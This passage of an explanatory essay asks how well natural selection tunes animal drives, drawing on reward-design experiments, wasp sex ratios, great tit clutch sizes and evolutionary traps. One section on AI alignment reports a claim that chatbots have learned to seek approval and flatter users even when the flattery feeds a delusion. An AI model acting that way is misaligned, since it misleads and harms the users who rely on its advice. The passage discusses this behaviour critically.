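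This example only rules out trial-and-error learning that uses grandchildren as feedback. An animal with a good enough world model (an internal representation of how its environment works) could want grandchildren and reason that eating ripe fruit would help it have them.

### When animals misjudge the consequences

Samuelson and Swinkels consider an animal that can reason in this way but sometimes makes mistakes. It makes one decision, such as whether to eat a piece of food. If it eats the food, it survives to reproduce with probability *p*, and if it doesn't, with probability *q*. It does not know either probability, so it forms estimates, *p̂* and *q̂*, from a noisy signal about each, using the same rule for both. Having to use the same rule is crucial to the model, and reflects the assumption that selection cannot equip an animal to interpret evidence correctly in every kind of situation.

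The animal gets a utility of 1 if it succeeds in reproducing and 0 if it fails. Accepting may also give it a utility *y*, which represents the pleasure of eating. It therefore accepts whenever *p̂* + *y* > *q̂*. Mutations alter *y*, and selection favors the value that produces the most successes.

If *p* and *q* really are equal, on average, in the cases where the animal thinks they are equal, then the best *y* is zero. The animal does best if it cares only about reproducing. Otherwise, the best *y* satisfies

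E(*p* − *q* | *p̂* − *q̂* = −*y*) = 0.

In words, the pleasure should leave the animal undecided in exactly those cases where accepting and rejecting are equally good on average.

In one of their examples, *p* is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the animal perceives it exactly. The chance of success without the food is always 1/3, but the animal's estimate of it is a random number between 0 and 1. When the two estimates are equal, *p* averages 1/2, so accepting the food raises the chance of success by 1/6 on average. When *p̂* is lower than *q̂* by an amount *t*, *p* averages (1 − *t*)/2. This falls to 1/3, the chance without the food, when *t* is 1/3, so the best *y* is 1/3.

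An animal that doesn't know *q* succeeds 50% of the time if it takes no pleasure in eating, and 52.5% of the time with the best *y*. An animal that knew *q* would succeed 55.6% of the time with no pleasure in eating. The pleasure therefore makes up four ninths of what the animal loses by not knowing *q*.

This animal is too optimistic about going hungry, but Samuelson and Swinkels give another example in which both estimates are right on average and the best *y* is still not zero. The best *y* depends on the animal's error in close cases, because a little more or less pleasure changes its decision only in those cases.

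The model also explains why some urges are almost impossible to resist. Suppose the true advantage of accepting averages *a* + *b*(*p̂* − *q̂*), where *b* measures how informative the animal's estimates are. The best *y* is then *a*/*b*. If *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.5, *y* is 0.2. If *b* is only 0.1, *y* is 1, which is as much as the animal gets from reproducing, and it will accept almost regardless of its beliefs. Samuelson and Swinkels give the example of blinking. People can put it off for a few seconds at most, and they rarely have reliable information that they shouldn't blink.

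Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection shaped animals' desires instead of correcting their beliefs because desires are easier to change. Mutations can easily make an animal like carrots a little more, whereas building in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects would require searching a vastly larger space of possible brains. They also show that if an animal fully understood its world, wanting only as many descendants as possible would work strictly better than also wanting food and sex for their own sake.

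However, the model does not explain why people care so little about fitness. The animal in it always values reproducing, and Samuelson and Swinkels note that it would do worse if it did not. The model explains only why selection would add other tastes, such as enjoying food, to a desire for descendants.

### Simulated agents that do better by wanting something else

In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues ran experiments to find the most useful wants. Their simulated agents used reinforcement learning, in which a learner comes to prefer actions that lead to more of a numerical reward. They defined an agent's fitness as the amount of food it ate in its lifetime, but they did not have to reward it for eating. They tried many rewards and recorded which ones produced the fittest agents.

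In one experiment, an agent lives in a 3 × 3 grid that walls divide into three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and the agent can see it only from there. When the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent plans from a record of what has followed each of its actions, but it wrongly assumes that its current observation contains everything relevant to what will happen next, when where the worm could be also depends on where the agent has already looked.

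| Reward | Average number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.09 |
| None, so the agent moves at random | 60.5 |
| Best reward found | 408.7 |

An agent rewarded only for eating usually eats one worm and then gets stuck, because it keeps expecting food where it found some before. It does far worse than an agent that gets no reward at all. The best reward puts a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on doing things the agent has not done lately. If the agent last took an action *c* steps ago in the same situation, the second part is 1 − 1/*c*, which is 0.5 after two steps and 0.99 after a hundred. An agent with this reward is still wrong about where the food is, but it soon gets less reward for staying in any one place, so it searches the corridors systematically and finds a worm about every 24 steps.

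The other experiment uses a larger grid with boxes in two of its four corners. A closed box always contains food, but the food escapes unless the agent eats it immediately after opening the box. An open box closes with probability 0.1 at each step. Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 rewards, and the best ones favored opening boxes as well as eating. Agents with these rewards learned to run back and forth between the boxes, while agents with the best reward based on eating alone mostly waited beside one of them.

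In one version of this experiment, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. An agent rewarded for opening boxes "played" with them during this time, so it had already learned where they were and how to open them when the food appeared. The reward for opening boxes had to be moderate, though, because some rewards led agents to keep both boxes open even more of the time but eat less.

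The search included rewards for eating alone, so it could not find anything worse, and Singh and colleagues chose the second ingredient of the foraging reward because they expected exploration to help. The size of the difference and the reason for it are therefore more informative than its direction. The researchers argue that the extra rewards compensate for the agents' limitations. A simple reward for fitness would be enough for an agent that could sense everything relevant, lived long enough in a stable world and had a learning method that was sure to find the best policy.

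The experiments probably understate the problem for real animals. A simulated agent senses each gain in fitness as it happens, because its fitness is measured by how much it eats. For an animal, eating is a proxy for reproduction, which may be years away.

### Drives had to work before brains could plan

Neither the model nor the experiments explain why the desire for fitness is so faint in people, who can at least understand what fitness is. Yudkowsky and Soares explain it by the order in which traits evolved. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, from the website of their 2025 book, they give the example of a squirrel. A squirrel that stored nuts to spread its genes would have to understand winter, eating and mating, and how each affects the next. The ancestors of squirrels had to survive winters long before any had a brain that could do this. A slight instinct to hide nuts was useful at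 once, and selection could strengthen it.

The same applies to taste. A desire for healthy food as such would have required genes for a concept of health, genes for knowledge of how healthy foods look and taste, and genes connecting that knowledge to what our ancestors wanted to eat. Selection could much more easily connect the taste of sugar to a system of pleasure that already existed.

Drives that arise this way can be crude. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, squirrels lose more than 70% of the nuts they hide, apparently because they forget where they put them. Beavers plug holes when they hear running water, but ignore visible leaks that an experimenter has silenced.

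Drives came first, but that does not explain why selection failed to add a desire for fitness later, once our ancestors could connect sex with babies and food with health. Samuelson and Swinkels supply part of an answer. In their model, the pleasure attached to an act should reflect only the part of its value that the animal's other wants and beliefs do not already capture. An animal that enjoys sex and knows how to get it does not need a separate taste for courtship. Similarly, an ancestor who already wanted food and sex, loved its children and was loyal to its relatives would have gained little from also wanting fitness, as long as the older drives led to nearly the same behavior.

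That only partly answers the question, because selection can act on small advantages over a long time. The rest of the answer depends on whether genes could have attached a desire to a concept that each brain has to learn for itself.

### Status as a proxy

A liking for food or sex would clearly have helped our ancestors to reproduce, but we need evidence that a desire for status did too. *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) combined 288 results from 46 studies. It left out industrial societies to limit the effects of contraception and modern medicine. It counted physical strength and size, hunting skill, wealth and political influence as measures of status. Its measures of reproductive success included how many wives a man had, how many children he had and how many survived.

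The overall correlation between men's status and reproductive success was 0.19 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.31), so status accounts for about 4% of the variation in reproductive success between men. If both follow bell curves, about 56% of men with above-average status have above-average reproductive success, compared with 44% of other men. The link is much weaker than in other primates, where von Rueden and Jaeggi found a correlation of 0.80 between male rank and mating success.

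The link between status and reproduction was about as strong among foragers (0.18) as among people who tend gardens (0.17) or practice more intensive agriculture (0.18). Herders had a higher figure of 0.29, though the difference was not statistically significant. These results suggest that status mattered before people began to farm and own land, even though many foragers share food and decide things together. *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals* also finds, in 90 human populations, that how unequally people reproduce varies little with how they get their food.

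Men's status was linked mainly to having more children. Its link with child survival was weak (0.08) and appeared only in societies where men can have several wives. *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project* reports that among the Tsimane of Bolivia, men who can win fights have more children within marriage, while men who are respected for their skill or character have more children and fewer of their children die.

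A correlation of 0.19 would be large enough for selection to favor a desire for status, if the correlation held for thousands of generations and men who wanted status more tended to get it. But von Rueden and Jaeggi measured how much status men had, not how much they wanted it, and healthy men might have both more status and more children for other reasons. Symons would also object that reproduction in living people shows what is useful now, not what selection built in the past. This objection is weaker here than for a study of a modern city, because the foragers in these studies live somewhat more as our ancestors did. Status is therefore a plausible but unproven proxy for fitness, and the evidence covers only men.

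Status, like taste, is easy to learn from. People can tell within moments whether others listen to them or ignore them, and they get this feedback every day.

### Did selection settle for goals that are easy to instill?

Some people who write about AI alignment find this history encouraging. They argue that it is very hard to get any agent to pursue inclusive fitness, because feedback about it is rare and much of it comes after the agent is dead. An agent gets frequent feedback about food, sex, love and revenge throughout its life, so they expect evolved creatures to have goals like these, which are easy to learn. They think selection's success with hunger and parental love is a better guide to what AI developers can achieve than its failure with the unusually difficult goal of fitness.

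The standard reply is that selection succeeded with these goals only because any goal would do if it was easy enough to instill and good enough to keep genes spreading. Selection had millions of lifetimes of trial and error to find such goals, and one badly designed animal was never a catastrophe for the world. AI developers have less freedom because they want particular goals, such as honesty, which may or may not be easy to instill.

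The optimists also point out that a few people do care about remote goals. Some philosophers devote their careers to the welfare of people who will live millions of years from now, although they will never get any feedback about it. Their concern grew out of thousands of years of accumulated culture, which was not available to selection when it shaped our drives. Developers could use that culture by training an AI system to imitate the human reasoning that leads to such concerns.

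Developers can give an AI system frequent feedback by scoring its every answer, but the feedback also has to distinguish the goal they want from others that would earn the same scores. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* that training data does not clearly separate being helpful from getting people to say you are helpful. They think current systems have learned the second, and they cite chatbots that flatter users even when the flattery feeds a delusion. Approval comes immediately, like a sweet taste, while the effects of advice may take months to appear.

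The optimists seem right that the complexity of human values doesn't explain why hunger was easier to instill than a desire for fitness. This is encouraging for goals that people can check as often and directly as the tongue detects sugar, but when people can judge success only by how an answer looks, more feedback may just strengthen the drive toward the proxy.

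## How closely do animals track fitness when they set sex ratio and clutch size?

Biologists can test how well selection tuned a few decisions by calculating the choice that would maximize fitness and comparing it with what animals do. It is hard to do this for drives such as the desire for sugar or status, because nobody can calculate how strong they should have been in an ancestor. The most precise comparisons concern how many sons and daughters a mother has.

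In a large population that mates freely, a mother should usually invest equally in sons and daughters. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so if there are fewer males than females, the average male has more offspring than the average female. Mothers with extra sons then gain more grandchildren, and sons become more common until the numbers are even. Fisher made this argument in 1930.

The argument fails when brothers compete with each other for mates. Many small wasps lay their eggs on another insect or inside a fig, where the offspring grow up and mate with one another before the daughters fly away. A mother who lays there alone gains nothing from extra sons, because a few sons can mate with all the daughters. Hamilton worked out the consequences of this "local mate competition" in 1967.

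### Hamilton's formula

Suppose *n* unrelated mothers each lay the same large number of eggs in one place, and a fraction *z* of the eggs are sons. The offspring mate at random, and each daughter mates once and has one brood. A mother passes her genes to these broods through her daughters and through her sons, who father 1/*n* of the broods on average.

Now suppose one mother replaces a daughter with a son. She loses the daughter's brood, and her sons lose the 1/*n* of a brood that they would have fathered with that daughter. The new son mates with (1 − *z*)/*z* females on average, but he takes 1/*n* of these matings from his own brothers. At the stable value of *z*, the gain equals the loss:

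(1 − *z*)/*z* × (1 − 1/*n*) = 1 + 1/*n*.

Multiplying both sides by *nz* gives (1 − *z*)(*n* − 1) = *z*(*n* + 1), so

*z* = (*n* − 1)/(2*n*).

Two mothers should each have 25% sons and five mothers 40%, and the proportion approaches Fisher's 50% as the number of mothers grows. For a single mother the formula gives zero, which biologists interpret as just enough sons to mate with her daughters. Hamilton called such a strategy "unbeatable", and *The rarer-sex effect* calls the idea biology's counterpart of the Nash equilibrium.

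Wasps need a slightly different formula, because their sons come from unfertilized eggs. A son's relatedness to his mother therefore does not depend on whom she mated with. But if she mated with her brother, her daughters also receive some of her genes through him, which makes daughters more valuable to her than sons. When *n* mothers lay in every patch, 1/*n* of matings are between siblings, and the stable fraction of sons becomes

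*z* = (*n* − 1)(2*n* − 1)/(*n*(4*n* − 1)).

Gardner and Hardy (2020), in *Adjustment of sex allocation to co‐foundress number and kinship*, extended this to a wasp that lays eggs beside her sisters. Her sons compete with her nephews, so she gains less when her sons win. If such groups are rare, the fraction of sons falls to (*n* − 1)<sup>2</sup>/(2*n*(4*n* − 1)).

| Mothers laying together | Sons, ordinary inheritance | Sons, unrelated wasps | Sons, wasps that are sisters |
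|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 21% | 4% |
| 5 | 40% | 38% | 8% |
| 10 | 45% | 44% | 10% |

These formulas are a demanding test because a mother who follows them has to adjust her behavior to her circumstances. Biologists call such a change within one lifetime facultative adjustment.

### Jewel wasps that lay second

The jewel wasp *Nasonia vitripennis*, which can carry the PSR chromosome, lays its eggs on fly pupae. Sometimes a female finds a pupa where another female has already laid eggs. If the first brood is mostly daughters, the second female's sons can mate with them.

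The same kind of calculation gives the best number of sons for the second mother. Suppose the first mother laid *m* sons, and the two broods together contain *E* eggs. Ignoring the small correction for wasps, the second mother does best if the pupa ends up with √(*mE*/2) sons in total. Suppose the first mother laid 100 eggs, 10 of them sons. If the second also lays 100, the best total is about 32 sons, so 22 of hers should be male. If she lays only 20, the best total is about 24, so 14 of hers should be male. If she lays 10, she should lay only sons, because even then the total falls short of the best number.

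John Werren tested this in 1980 by offering pupae to one female and then to another from a strain with a different eye color, so he could tell their offspring apart. The first females' broods were about 9% sons. Second females laid almost all sons when their broods were small relative to the first female's, and more daughters as their share of the eggs increased. The University of Maryland's *PARASITOID SEX RATIOS*, a guide for student experiments, still presents the result for small second broods as a prediction to test.

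In *Facultative sex ratio adjustment in natural populations of wasps*, Burton-Chellew, Koevoets and colleagues found that a wild female's proportion of sons depended on her share of the eggs on a host, but not on how many other mothers had laid there or whether they were her relatives.

Shuker and West (2004), in *Information constraints and the precision of adaptation*, found that *Nasonia* females adjust their sex ratios mostly in response to other females' eggs, and less in response to the females themselves. Researchers had usually assumed that they respond to the other females. Even when several females are on a patch together, they rely mainly on the eggs, which is the cue a female would use if she arrived after the others had left. Shuker and West think this may explain why *Nasonia* sex ratios vary as much as they do.

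*Nasonia* females also do not use all the information relevant to their sex ratios. In theory, a female that has mated with her brother should lay a higher proportion of daughters than one that has mated with an unrelated male. Shuker, Reece and colleagues (2004), in *Sib-mating does not lead to facultative sex ratio adjustment*, found no such difference. Perhaps a female cannot recognize her brother, or perhaps the benefit of adjusting is too small for selection to have produced the response.

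Physical limits sometimes prevent a female from producing the sex ratio that would maximize her fitness. A female wasp needs sperm to produce daughters, and she can run out. In *Sperm Limitation Produces Male Biased Offspring Sex Ratios in the Wasp* (2022), Holditch, Ochoa and colleagues gave 12 mated females six hosts each, one after another, and counted 3,696 offspring. The proportion of sons rose in later broods, although no other mother was present. The experiment used few females, all from a commercial laboratory strain, but the researchers cite a report that up to 18% of females in wild populations have run out of sperm.

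### Fig wasps and the order of laying

Biologists can count fig wasp mothers in nature. A female squeezes into a fig through a tiny opening, often losing her wings, and in many species she dies inside after laying her eggs. Her offspring mate in the fig, so a biologist who opens it shortly before they leave can count both the offspring and their mothers' bodies.

Allen Herre's 1985 study of three wasp species in Panama found that the proportion of sons rose with the number of mothers. For a given number of mothers, the proportion was also lower in the more inbred species, as expected from the correction for inbreeding in wasps.

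*Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems* (Greeff and Kjellberg, 2022) compiles 36 data sets on 25 species. Of the 33 data sets with figures for two mothers, only two show a lower proportion of sons when a second mother is present. However, the wasps usually adjust too little. The proportion of sons averages 1.5 percentage points below the formula's value in broods from two mothers and 4.3 points below it in broods from three. Some of this gap may come from counting only survivors. In one species, 23% of male larvae die, compared with less than 7% of females.

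Single mothers, on the other hand, have about 12% sons. That seems more than mating requires, but males must also chew the tunnel through which their sisters escape. In one species, a lone male succeeds 63% of the time and four males 89%.

The biologist Steven Orzack has objected that most of these studies compare averages. If half the mothers in a population produced 10% sons and the other half produced 30%, the average could match a prediction of 20% even though no mother produced 20%. Greeff and Kjellberg agree, and point out that no study of fig wasps has tested whether such differences between mothers are inherited. They think biologists have exaggerated both how well the wasps' behavior fits the predictions and how subtle it is.

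Part of the adjustment may need no information about other mothers at all. Fig wasps typically lay most of their sons first and then mostly daughters. Imagine a fig with room for 200 eggs, and a species whose females each carry 200 eggs and always lay 20 sons before any daughters. If the mothers share the space equally, the results are:

| Mothers in the fig | Eggs laid by each | Sons under the fixed rule | Sons under the wasp formula |
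|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 10% | just enough |
| 2 | 100 | 20% | 21% |
| 4 | 50 | 40% | 35% |
| 10 | 20 | 100% | 44% |

The fixed rule does very well with two mothers and badly with ten. Real fig wasps also produce too many sons when there are more mothers than there would be in nature, which suggests they use a similar rule. *Non-quantitative adjustment of offspring sex ratios in pollinating fig wasps*, based on experiments in southern China, attributes the whole increase in sons to mothers interfering with each other.

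That cannot fully explain every species. In two species, researchers put a second female in the fig but prevented her from producing offspring, in one case by cutting off her egg-laying organ. The first female still had more sons. Greeff and Kjellberg list 13 species in which mothers seem to lay in the fixed order and also increase the number of sons.

### How a wasp might detect relatives

A mother wasp should lay fewer sons beside her sisters than beside strangers, but most tested wasps do not make this adjustment. *Wasp sex ratios when females on a patch are related* (2004) reports two experiments in which *Nasonia* females laid the same proportion of sons whether or not they were laying with a relative. The predicted pattern also did not appear in a combined analysis of several species.

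*Goniozus nephantidis*, whose females can recognize kin, is an exception. Abdi and colleagues confined females in groups of up to eight and found about 10% sons when the mothers were sisters, the same as for a mother alone, and about 40% when they were not. Gardner and Hardy's formulas fit these results better than Hamilton's but explained only about 9% of the variation between broods, and the best fit required no inbreeding, which is unlikely in this species. The long confinement also killed many offspring, so the sex ratio among the survivors may differ from the ratio the mothers laid.

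Wasps of the genus *Melittobia* long seemed to contradict Hamilton. In the laboratory, only about 2% of their offspring were sons, and the figure hardly changed when many mothers laid together. Jun Abe and colleagues explained much of this in 2021 by studying the wasps in the wild, where they attack insects such as the giant resin bee. According to JST's *A story of amazing cooperation!* (2021), a *Melittobia* female can walk to another pupa in the nest where she grew up or fly to a distant nest. DNA tests showed that females laying together near home were relatives, and these females laid almost only daughters however many mothers there were. Females that had flown far were unrelated to each other and laid more sons.

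The females probably do not recognize their relatives, since in the laboratory they laid the same proportion of sons with sisters as with strangers. Abe and colleagues suggest that a female instead relies on how far she has travelled, because one that has stayed near home is likely to be among kin (summarized in Keio University's *Mystery Solved of Wasps That Barely Produce Males*, 2021). This would also explain the earlier results, because laboratory wasps never fly to a distant nest.

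Gardner and Hardy's formula leaves part of the puzzle unexplained. For seven sisters laying together, it gives about 10% sons, still well above 2%. Heavy inbreeding would lower the figure, but *Cooperative interactions among females can lead to even more extraordinary sex ratios* argues that local mate competition alone does not seem to account for ratios this extreme, and that cooperation between females may help explain them.

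### Lack's hypothesis and the great tits of Wytham

Clutch size, the number of eggs a bird lays in one nesting attempt, is a harder test because the best number depends on food, weather and the parents themselves. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* recounts David Lack's proposal that birds lay as many eggs as will produce the largest brood they can normally feed. Lack argued that selection works on individuals, so a bird that lays fewer eggs than it could successfully raise will leave fewer descendants than its rivals. He was responding to an earlier view among ornithologists that birds in dangerous environments laid more eggs to keep the species going.

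More chicks mean less food for each. Suppose a chick's chance of surviving to breed is 20% minus one percentage point for every egg in the clutch. A clutch of 8 then produces 8 × 0.12 = 0.96 survivors on average, a clutch of 10 produces 1.00, and a clutch of 12 produces 0.96. Biologists call the clutch size that produces the most survivors, here 10, the "Lack clutch" (defined in *A genetic tool to manipulate litter size*).

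The best-known tests come from Wytham Woods near Oxford, which has had about 1,000 nest boxes since 1960. *Quantitative Assessment of the Importance of Phenotypic Plasticity* describes how researchers visit the boxes each spring, count the great tits' eggs and put rings on the nestlings' legs. When a ringed bird returns to breed, they know which clutch it came from, but they miss any that settle elsewhere.

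Mark Boyce and Christopher Perrins analyzed the records for 1960 to 1982. The average clutch was about 8.5 eggs, but clutches of 12 produced the most surviving young, so the birds seemed to be laying three or four eggs too few. In 1987 Boyce and Perrins proposed that large clutches do especially badly in bad years. One very bad year can cancel the gains from several good ones, as with the annual plant whose seeds all germinate at once.

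For example, suppose birds with large clutches multiply their numbers by 1.8 in a good year and 0.4 in a bad one, while birds with smaller clutches multiply theirs by 1.3 and 0.8. Large clutches have the higher average, 1.1 against 1.05. But after one good year and one bad year, the birds with large clutches have shrunk to 0.72 of their original number and those with smaller clutches have grown to 1.04 of theirs, so selection over many years would favor the smaller clutch.

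Another explanation is that pairs differ in how many young they can raise. A pair with a good territory may do best with 11 eggs and a pair with a poor one with 7. If each lays its own best number, the average is 9 and the most productive clutch is 11, yet neither pair would gain by changing. Comparing different pairs can't show whether each lays its own best number, so Richard Pettifor, Perrins and Robin McCleery moved newly hatched chicks between nests. They reported in 1988 that pairs tended to have the most young survive to breed when they raised as many chicks as they had laid eggs. Pairs given extra chicks did worse, as did pairs left with fewer.

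This experiment is better evidence than the comparison between pairs because it changes the size of the brood without changing the parents. It suggests that the birds in Wytham were not laying too few eggs after all, though bad years could still affect the best number for each pair. However, parents given extra chicks do not have to lay or incubate the extra eggs, so the experiment understates the burden of a larger clutch.

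More recent work has not always found a penalty for larger broods. *No evidence for associations between brood size, gut microbiome diversity and survival* describes a 2020 experiment in Finland. Researchers moved two great tit chicks from some broods to others and found no evidence that brood size affected the nestlings' survival. The experiment covered only one season, and the penalty may appear mainly in bad years, so I don't think it refutes the Wytham results.

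Birds that adjust their clutch size need cues, as wasps do, and one cue seems to be nest size. *Variation in clutch size in relation to nest size in birds* reanalyzes Hans Löhrl's data on great tits that could choose between boxes with floors of 64 and 314 square centimeters. Those in the larger boxes laid about two more eggs. Löhrl also exchanged boxes while the birds were laying, and their clutches changed with floor size, which suggests that the difference didn't arise only because stronger birds took the larger boxes.

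### Why accuracy depends on experience

Selection can correct a mistake only if animals make it often enough to matter. Suppose a mother loses 5% of her offspring because she responds badly to a rare situation, but only one mother in a thousand meets that situation. The mistake then lowers average fitness by 0.005%. Greeff and Kjellberg estimate that selection in a population of 5,000 can remove a disadvantage as small as about 0.01%, so this mistake could easily persist in a population of that size.

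Herre looked for this pattern in 13 species of Panamanian fig wasp in 1987. Species in which the number of mothers varied a great deal from fig to fig adjusted their sex ratios more than species in which nearly every fig had a single mother. Within a species, sex ratios came closest to the predictions in figs with the numbers of mothers that the species encountered most often. Greeff and Kjellberg likewise do not expect wasps that almost always lay eggs alone to respond accurately to even one other mother.

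The size of the fitness benefit also matters. In a population where everyone else has equal numbers of sons and daughters, a lone fig wasp that lays only 10% sons raises her fitness by 80%, because 90% of her eggs become daughters instead of 50%. Fine adjustments add much less. In one of Greeff and Kjellberg's examples, two mothers lay 210 eggs each and the ideal number of sons is 45, but a mother who has between 42 and 48 loses at most a thousandth of her fitness, so it is unsurprising that wasps get the large bias right but are less accurate on the details.

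Like the bacterium that swims toward sugar, a wasp can do all this without representing fitness. A rule such as "lay sons first" or "lay more sons if there are other eggs here" is short and depends on things a wasp can detect. Wasps' mistakes also seem to be those of an animal following such rules. Females of one fig wasp, *Ceratosolen galili*, adjust their sex ratio when females of another species are in the fig, although the other species' sons do not compete with theirs. In *Blastophaga nipponica*, a mother responds to a second female who enters within half an hour but not to one who enters four hours later. A mother who was trying to maximize her descendants, and could tell what was happening around her, would not adjust for the other species and would respond to the later female too.

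A fixed rule can still work in a situation it did not evolve for. Females of *Ceratosolen fusciceps* do not normally enter a second fig. When researchers moved some from their first fig to a new one, the wasps started over by laying mostly sons, as females do in another species that regularly visits more than one fig. This is a sensible way to start a new brood, but it works only because a new fig happens to trigger the same laying sequence. If the cue had produced a poor sex ratio, the wasps would have had no goal of fitness to make them correct it.

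## What do selected drives do when the environment changes?

A fig wasp's laying rule still works when the wasp starts again in a second fig, but rules that depend on cues can misfire when animals meet things their ancestors never met. Biologists use the term supernormal stimulus for an object, usually artificial, that triggers a response more strongly than the natural object does. An evolutionary trap is a situation in which an evolved response lowers an animal's survival or reproduction because the environment has suddenly changed. Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002), in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, attribute traps to "formerly reliable cues" that are no longer associated with good outcomes. They warn that a trapped population can go extinct if it shrinks too far before it adapts.

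The two often occur together, but they don't have to. A frog is in a trap if it lays its eggs in a pond that now dries up too early, even if the pond looks just as it always did.

### Gull chicks and artificial bills

The classic experiments on supernormal stimuli used herring gull chicks, which peck at the red patch on a parent's yellow bill when they want food. Niko Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck reported in 1950 that chicks pecked even faster at a long, thin red rod with three white stripes at the end. They suggested that a chick crouching in the nest first sees its parent's bill from an angle that makes it look rather like the rod. Later experiments gave little support to this idea and some evidence that chicks simply like food that is thin, red and striped, but could not rule out other explanations.

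Tinbergen also tested how the presence, color and position of the patch affected pecking (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009, *Tinbergen revisited*). According to a news report copied on a photo-diary page, *Life in Newburgh on Ythan*, his original data made colors other than red look more attractive than he later reported. He ran another experiment that presented red and black equally, found that chicks preferred red, and used the result to adjust the earlier figures. He explained this at first, but his books of 1951 and 1953 presented the adjusted figures as raw data. This doesn't undermine the result with the striped rod, because the adjustment concerns only the color of the patch, but it is a reason not to rely on the textbook version of the color experiments.

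### Why selection leaves a preference open at the top

Many insects that breed in water find it by looking for horizontally polarized light, whose waves vibrate mostly from side to side. Light becomes polarized this way when it reflects off a smooth, level surface. Forgan, Cohen Suárez and colleagues (2026) report in *Disentangling the visual cues of an evolutionary trap for aquatic insects* that natural bodies of water polarize roughly 30–80% of the light they reflect. Some artificial surfaces polarize 95–100%, and asphalt, dark cars and solar panels all polarize light more strongly than natural water does.

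An insect might inherit one of two rules. The first is to lay eggs on the most polarizing surface in sight. The second is the same, except that the insect ignores any surface that polarizes more than 85%. In a landscape without artificial surfaces, both rules always pick the same place, so insects that follow them have the same number of offspring and selection cannot favor the rule with the limit. Below 80%, though, selection may well have favored a stronger response to stronger polarization, which can indicate deeper or calmer water. Insects could therefore evolve a preference that keeps rising with polarization, since nothing in their history would have made it fall at the highest levels. If someone then builds a road beside the river, an insect with the first rule lays its eggs on the road, because the road polarizes light more strongly than the water.

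This is an example of the problem in item 21 of MIRI's list, which is that many goals fit the same past behavior. The two rules here differ by only one number.

Robertson (2017) reports that aquatic insects now commonly prefer to lay their eggs on asphalt and buildings. Eggs laid on a road are lost. The attraction can be strong even with real water nearby. Forgan and colleagues put black trays of vegetable oil one or two meters from the Shenandoah River in Virginia on six summer evenings and caught 810 flies, 87% of them from families that tend to lay eggs in water. Trays with white lines covering 2.2% of their surface caught 58% fewer long-legged flies, the most common family. Forgan and colleagues counted the flies that landed, not the offspring they lost, and say that the effect of such surfaces on whole populations is unclear.

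### Beetles on beer bottles

In 1983 the biologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described male Australian jewel beetles trying to mate with brown beer bottles. They set out four bottles on open ground, and two had attracted beetles within half an hour. According to their note, quoted in KUNC's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013), six males mounted the bottles and none left unless the researchers moved it. One beetle held on while ants bit its genitals. Rentz later told Live Science, in *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles*, that pieces of beetles killed by ants littered the ground around some of the more attractive bottles.

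*Ecological novelty and the emergence of evolutionary traps* (Robertson, Rehage and Sih, 2013) uses the beetle as one of its examples. According to a figure caption from the paper, reproduced in ideonexus's *Bird Feeders, Pornography, and Other Evolutionary Traps*, the bottle has stronger versions of the color and reflection that males associate with females. Four bottles and six beetles are enough to show that males mistake bottles for females, but not to estimate how much this harms a population.

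Gwynne told Live Science that males make such mistakes because sperm takes little to produce, so a male loses little in a wasted mating, while females put much more into reproduction. Suppose a mistake lowers a male's fitness by *C* and mating with a real female raises it by *G*. Mounting an object then raises his expected fitness whenever the chance that it is a female exceeds *C*/(*C* + *G*). If *C* is a hundredth of *G*, that is about 1%. Being so easily fooled was therefore sensible as long as mistakes were brief. It is no longer sensible with the bottle, because a male that doesn't leave can lose far more than *C*.

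Robertson and Blumstein (2019) point out that in the most severe traps, animals prefer the option that is worst for their fitness. This happens when a harmful option has the cues that used to mark the best one. An animal that ignored the cues and chose at random would do better.

### What people eat when the food changes

The best-controlled evidence about a human drive comes from feeding trials. In *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019) kept 20 adults in a hospital ward for four weeks. They offered each participant two weeks of a diet made mostly of ultra-processed food and two weeks of a diet with none, and half started with each. Ultra-processed food is industrially made from cheap ingredients and additives. The researchers matched the meals they offered for calories, sugar, fat, fiber and salt, and told everyone to eat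 as much or as little as they liked.

People ate 508 kcal more a day on the ultra-processed diet. They gained 0.9 kg on it and lost 0.9 kg on the other diet. The extra calories came from carbohydrates and fat, with hardly any from protein.

Hall and colleagues' results don't fit very well with the idea, which they attribute to others, that ultra-processed food is a supernormal stimulus. Participants rated the two diets about equally pleasant and ate about the same amount of sugar on each, 93 grams a day against 97. Sweetness therefore can't explain the extra 508 kcal, though the trial doesn't show that sweetness is harmless, because the researchers had matched the meals for sugar.

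Energy density might explain why people took in more calories on the ultra-processed diet. As eaten, that diet contained 1.36 kcal per gram and the unprocessed diet 1.09. Someone who ate 2,500 kcal a day of the unprocessed diet, and then the same weight of the ultra-processed one, would take in about 620 kcal more a day. The trial found a smaller difference, roughly what we would expect if people judged their food mainly by its bulk, though they probably also notice calories to some extent. *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?*, which reanalyzed the meal data, concluded that people are sensitive to calories when meals are rich in energy.

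Participants also ate the ultra-processed meals faster, perhaps because softer food needs less chewing, so they may have eaten too much before they felt full. They may also have eaten more food overall to get enough protein, because the ultra-processed diet had slightly less of it. Hall and colleagues calculated that protein could explain at most about half of the difference.

*Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake* (2026), a reanalysis of the trial, argues that the foods people chose on the unprocessed diet lowered their calorie intake, an effect it calls "micronutrient deleveraging". If that is right, the trial partly shows that people choose food well when the options are more like what our ancestors ate.

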